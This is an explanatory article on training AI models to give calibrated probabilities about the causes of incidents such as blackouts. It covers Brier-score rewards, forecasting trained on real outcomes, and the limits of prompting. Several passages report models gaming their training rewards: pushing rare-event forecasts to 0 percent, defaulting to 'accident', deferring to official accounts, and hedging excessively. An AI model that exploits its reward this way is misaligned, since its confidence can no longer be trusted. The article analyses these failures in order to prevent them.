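For incidents, however, the model would have to imitate the teacher's probabilities. The program in the flight task gave only its top choice of flight. A teacher that gave only the most likely cause would answer "mundane" whether the probability of a non-mundane cause was 1 percent or 40 percent, so the model would not learn the difference.

The larger problem is that nobody has an ideal model of outages. Google Research acknowledges that the Bayesian strategy is often hard to specify in real life. Researchers could instead invent cases, like the van example, where they choose the frequencies and can calculate every answer exactly. By changing the frequencies from case to case, they could teach the model to use whatever rates it is given, without teaching it any particular real-world rate.

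The teacher can take base rates from real records where they exist. Likelihood ratios are harder to estimate, because nobody records how often vans are seen near substations on ordinary nights. Experts could give a range instead. With a prior of 1 percent, a ratio of 3 gives a probability of 2.9 percent and a ratio of 10 gives 9.2 percent, so the model could learn to answer "roughly 3 to 9 percent" and state what the estimate depends on.

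There is some evidence that the skill transfers. After training on flights, the models also did better at recommending hotels and at web shopping, where the ideal strategy is harder to write down. But these tasks closely resemble the original, because the user again has stable preferences and reveals them through choices. Explaining an outage is much less similar, since the evidence includes rumours and statements from self-interested officials.

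### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model without an ideal teacher, as long as answers can be scored once the truth is known. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and saying "I don't know" earns nothing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and its confidence q that the answer was right. The reward was

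R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

Both terms are necessary. Suppose the best available explanation has a 60 percent chance of being right. Under the Brier term alone, stating it with 60 percent confidence would score −0.24 on average, while naming an absurd cause with 0 percent confidence would score 0. With both terms, the sensible answer scores 0.36 on average and the absurd one still scores 0. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score would bring the problem back, because the sensible answer would then average about −0.07.

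Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence:

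| Reward used in training | Right, trained task (%) | Calibration gap (points) | Right, six other tests (%) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the gap on the trained task but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests the gap was still 21 points, less than half the gap after ordinary training. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

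This reward scores only the cause that the model names, so a model that always named an equipment fault would get no feedback on its probability for sabotage. Scoring the model's probabilities for a fixed list of causes, as in the test described earlier, would solve this. It would also make the logarithmic score safe to use, because the model could no longer choose an absurd cause to be scored on.

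### Learning from what happened

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p. Its reward was its Brier score with a minus sign, −(p − y)². The first runs used 10,000 questions, and later ones added 100,000 that a program had generated. The model met each question only once, in date order, because returning to a question after its outcome was known taught the model the outcome itself. These are the results on 1,265 later questions, where lower is better in both columns:

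| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 8.9 |
| The trained model, combining seven answers | 0.190 | 6.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 9.3 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 4.3 |

The small model overtook o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models, but remained well behind the market. Some of its improvement probably came from combining seven answers.

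One version of the training made the model badly overconfident. The model put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them at exactly 0 or 100 percent. For instance, it gave a probability of 0 to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, which was unlikely but clearly possible.

Turtel and colleagues traced this to a standard step in the training method. The method samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5 percent, and the model answers "0 percent" twice and "5 percent" twice. If the event doesn't happen, the answers of 0 percent score 0.0025 higher than the others. If it does happen, they score 0.0975 lower. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in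 size, so every answer ends up exactly one point above or below the average. The answer of 0 percent then scores above average 95 times in 100, so training pushes the model towards it.

Without the division, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, and 5 percent is the better answer. When the researchers removed the division, only 7.9 percent of forecasts were in the extreme ranges. But the model began mixing Chinese into its English and producing gibberish, so they added penalties for such text. Anyone training a model on incidents would need to watch for extreme forecasts, since the division would push the forecast for a rare event such as sabotage to 0 percent. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping the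 training early.

Other researchers later extended the approach. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a proper scoring rule to train a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and again improved its Brier score. The system in *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and assigns rewards when the events resolve. The answers can't leak into the training because they don't exist when the model makes its forecasts.

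*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions to search and forecast. It beat every frontier model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5 by a narrow margin, at about 5 percent of the cost. Training reduced its calibration gap from 18.5 to 12.8 points, and from 17.0 to 10.3 in a run without search, so the gain did not come only from finding better evidence.

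Most of this work concerns yes-or-no questions, but someone asking about a blackout wants to know which of many possible causes was responsible. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* comes closer to that task by training an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions made from daily news. The trained model matched the much larger GPT-OSS-120B at forecasting, and its calibration improved.

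Outcomes are a noisy guide, however, because a careless estimate can score better than a careful one on a single incident. The noise averages out over thousands of cases, but deliberate incidents are scarce. One response is to reward the reasoning as well. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a reward that penalises changes in probability that the evidence doesn't support. A model graded this way after each stage of its research, with some extra fine-tuning, had a Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.179 for one graded once at the end. The difference is very small, but the idea suits incidents because a judge can assess an update before anyone knows the cause.

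### Replaying past events

Training on live events is slow, so *Forecast-Dojo* uses past ones. It combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles. A model answers the same question as of several past dates, can search only the news available by each date, and gets a score immediately. Developers could train models the same way on an archive of early evidence about incidents.

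Twelve models forecast 230 of the events, and searching the news improved the Brier score of all 12. The forecasts improved most when a lot of new evidence had appeared. Between one date and the next, the average score fell by 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. The best score was 0.546, by GPT-5.6 Sol, while market prices scored 0.498. (These scores add up the errors over all the options, so they are higher than those in the previous table.)

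The researchers had a large Qwen model research other, earlier events, then fine-tuned a smaller one to imitate it. The small model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749, and it favoured the right outcome in 42.8 percent of its forecasts, up from 34.8 percent.

Dividing the probability equally among the options would have scored 0.771, and training took the model from much worse than that to slightly better. Before training, the model already picked the right outcome more often than the 22.9 percent expected by chance, but it scored badly because it was overconfident. The trained model also made 3.7 searches and other tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4, so it probably improved by doing more research as well as by judging the evidence better.

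### Can a better prompt do the same job?

Changing a model's prompt takes much less work than training it. The Forecast-Dojo prompt includes instructions to start from a base rate and "Move from your base rate only as far as the evidence justifies". Under these instructions, strong, specific evidence should move the forecast a long way, weak evidence should move it very little, and nothing uncertain should get a probability of 0 or 1. This is good advice, but nobody knows how much it helped, because the researchers tested all 12 models only with this prompt.

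Part of the prompt would also need rewriting for incidents. It estimates the chance that an event will happen within t years, after k such events in the past n years, as

1 − e^(−kt/n)

If a country has had two attacks on its grid in ten years, the chance of at least one in the next year is about 18 percent. That is the right base rate for predicting an attack, but not for explaining an outage. If the country had 2,000 outages in those ten years, only 0.1 percent were attacks. A chatbot that applied the 18 percent to a particular outage would start with an estimate 180 times too high.

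Another popular idea is to ask a model for several estimates and combine them, since averaging people's repeated guesses can improve accuracy. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on base-rate problems and other tasks. In one set of problems, a test catches 90 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The probability that a flagged case is true is then 8.3 percent if the base rate is 1 percent, 50 percent if it is 10 percent, and 79.4 percent if it is 30 percent.

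In a later experiment, Jhang compared asking for several estimates with and without a weight for each. Asking for weights increased the average error on the Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points because it made the estimates themselves worse. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

A short prompt that had the model work through the calculation brought the error close to zero. But it helps only when the user supplies the rates, which people asking about a blackout rarely do. Jhang also found that even models with nearly perfect arithmetic could change their answers depending on how a question was framed. Asking for the probabilities of three exhaustive options together and rescaling them to total 100 percent reduced one measure of error but did not clearly improve accuracy.

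Prompting also improved calibration less than training did in Damani and colleagues' experiments. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its calibration gap from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier score had a gap of 9 points without that analysis and 3 points with it.

### A training set for incidents

A training set could start with invented incidents, including pairs like those described for testing, which differ in one respect. Real incidents would come next, prepared and scored as for a test. They should include some that investigators never resolved, since models can learn to withhold a conclusion.

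Real incidents, especially deliberate ones, will be scarce, so a developer would have to rely heavily on forecasting questions and invented cases. Calibration learned from these may not carry over well to real incidents, since a 21-point calibration gap remained on unfamiliar tests in Damani and colleagues' study.

Such training could easily teach the model to answer "accident" every time. In the earlier example of 100 incidents, picking out the ten suspicious ones would greatly help an investigator, but it improved the average Brier score by only about 0.02 over always answering 5 percent. Turtel and colleagues gave −1 to any answer without a readable probability, so under that rule the model could gain about as much by making the probability readable in one answer out of 40.

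Adding more deliberate cases would strengthen the training signal but teach the wrong base rate. A model trained on equal numbers of deliberate and mundane incidents would start from even odds, when the real odds are 1 to 99. If it then gave a 90 percent probability that an incident was deliberate, or odds of 9 to 1, the correct odds would be 9 to 99, or 8.3 percent. The developer could correct for this by reweighting the cases, as in a test. It would be better still to state the base rate in every case and vary it enough that the model had to read it.

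The model could also learn to repeat the first official account. If final reports confirm that account in 95 percent of the training incidents, a model can earn a good reward by assigning it a 95 percent probability and ignoring all other evidence. Using findings from independent bodies and including copies of each case without the official statement, as suggested for tests, would help here too. Removing the model's internal deference to authority would be a cruder solution.

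Worked examples carry a similar risk if their writer already knows the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can lead to reasoning that rationalises it. A writer who knew about the router in El Dorado could make it seem the obvious cause from the first hour. A model trained on such examples would learn to pick one component early and argue for it confidently. The writer should see only the early evidence, and the developer should keep examples whose probabilities were sound, even when the cause rated most likely turned out to be wrong.

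Finally, the model might learn to hedge every answer. A proper scoring rule discourages hedging in the numerical estimates, but it doesn't score the surrounding text, so a model could add so many caveats to a good estimate that nobody would act on it. Earlier work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, which Damani and colleagues describe, suggests a remedy. A second model reads the answer and infers how confident it sounds, and the reward depends on that inference. For incidents, the second model could replace the readers who judge an explanation without its number, and its estimate could be part of the reward.

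Later training can undo these gains. Post-training has shifted the estimates of Qwen and Llama models in opposite directions, apparently unintentionally, so developers should repeat the calibration tests on the finished chatbot.
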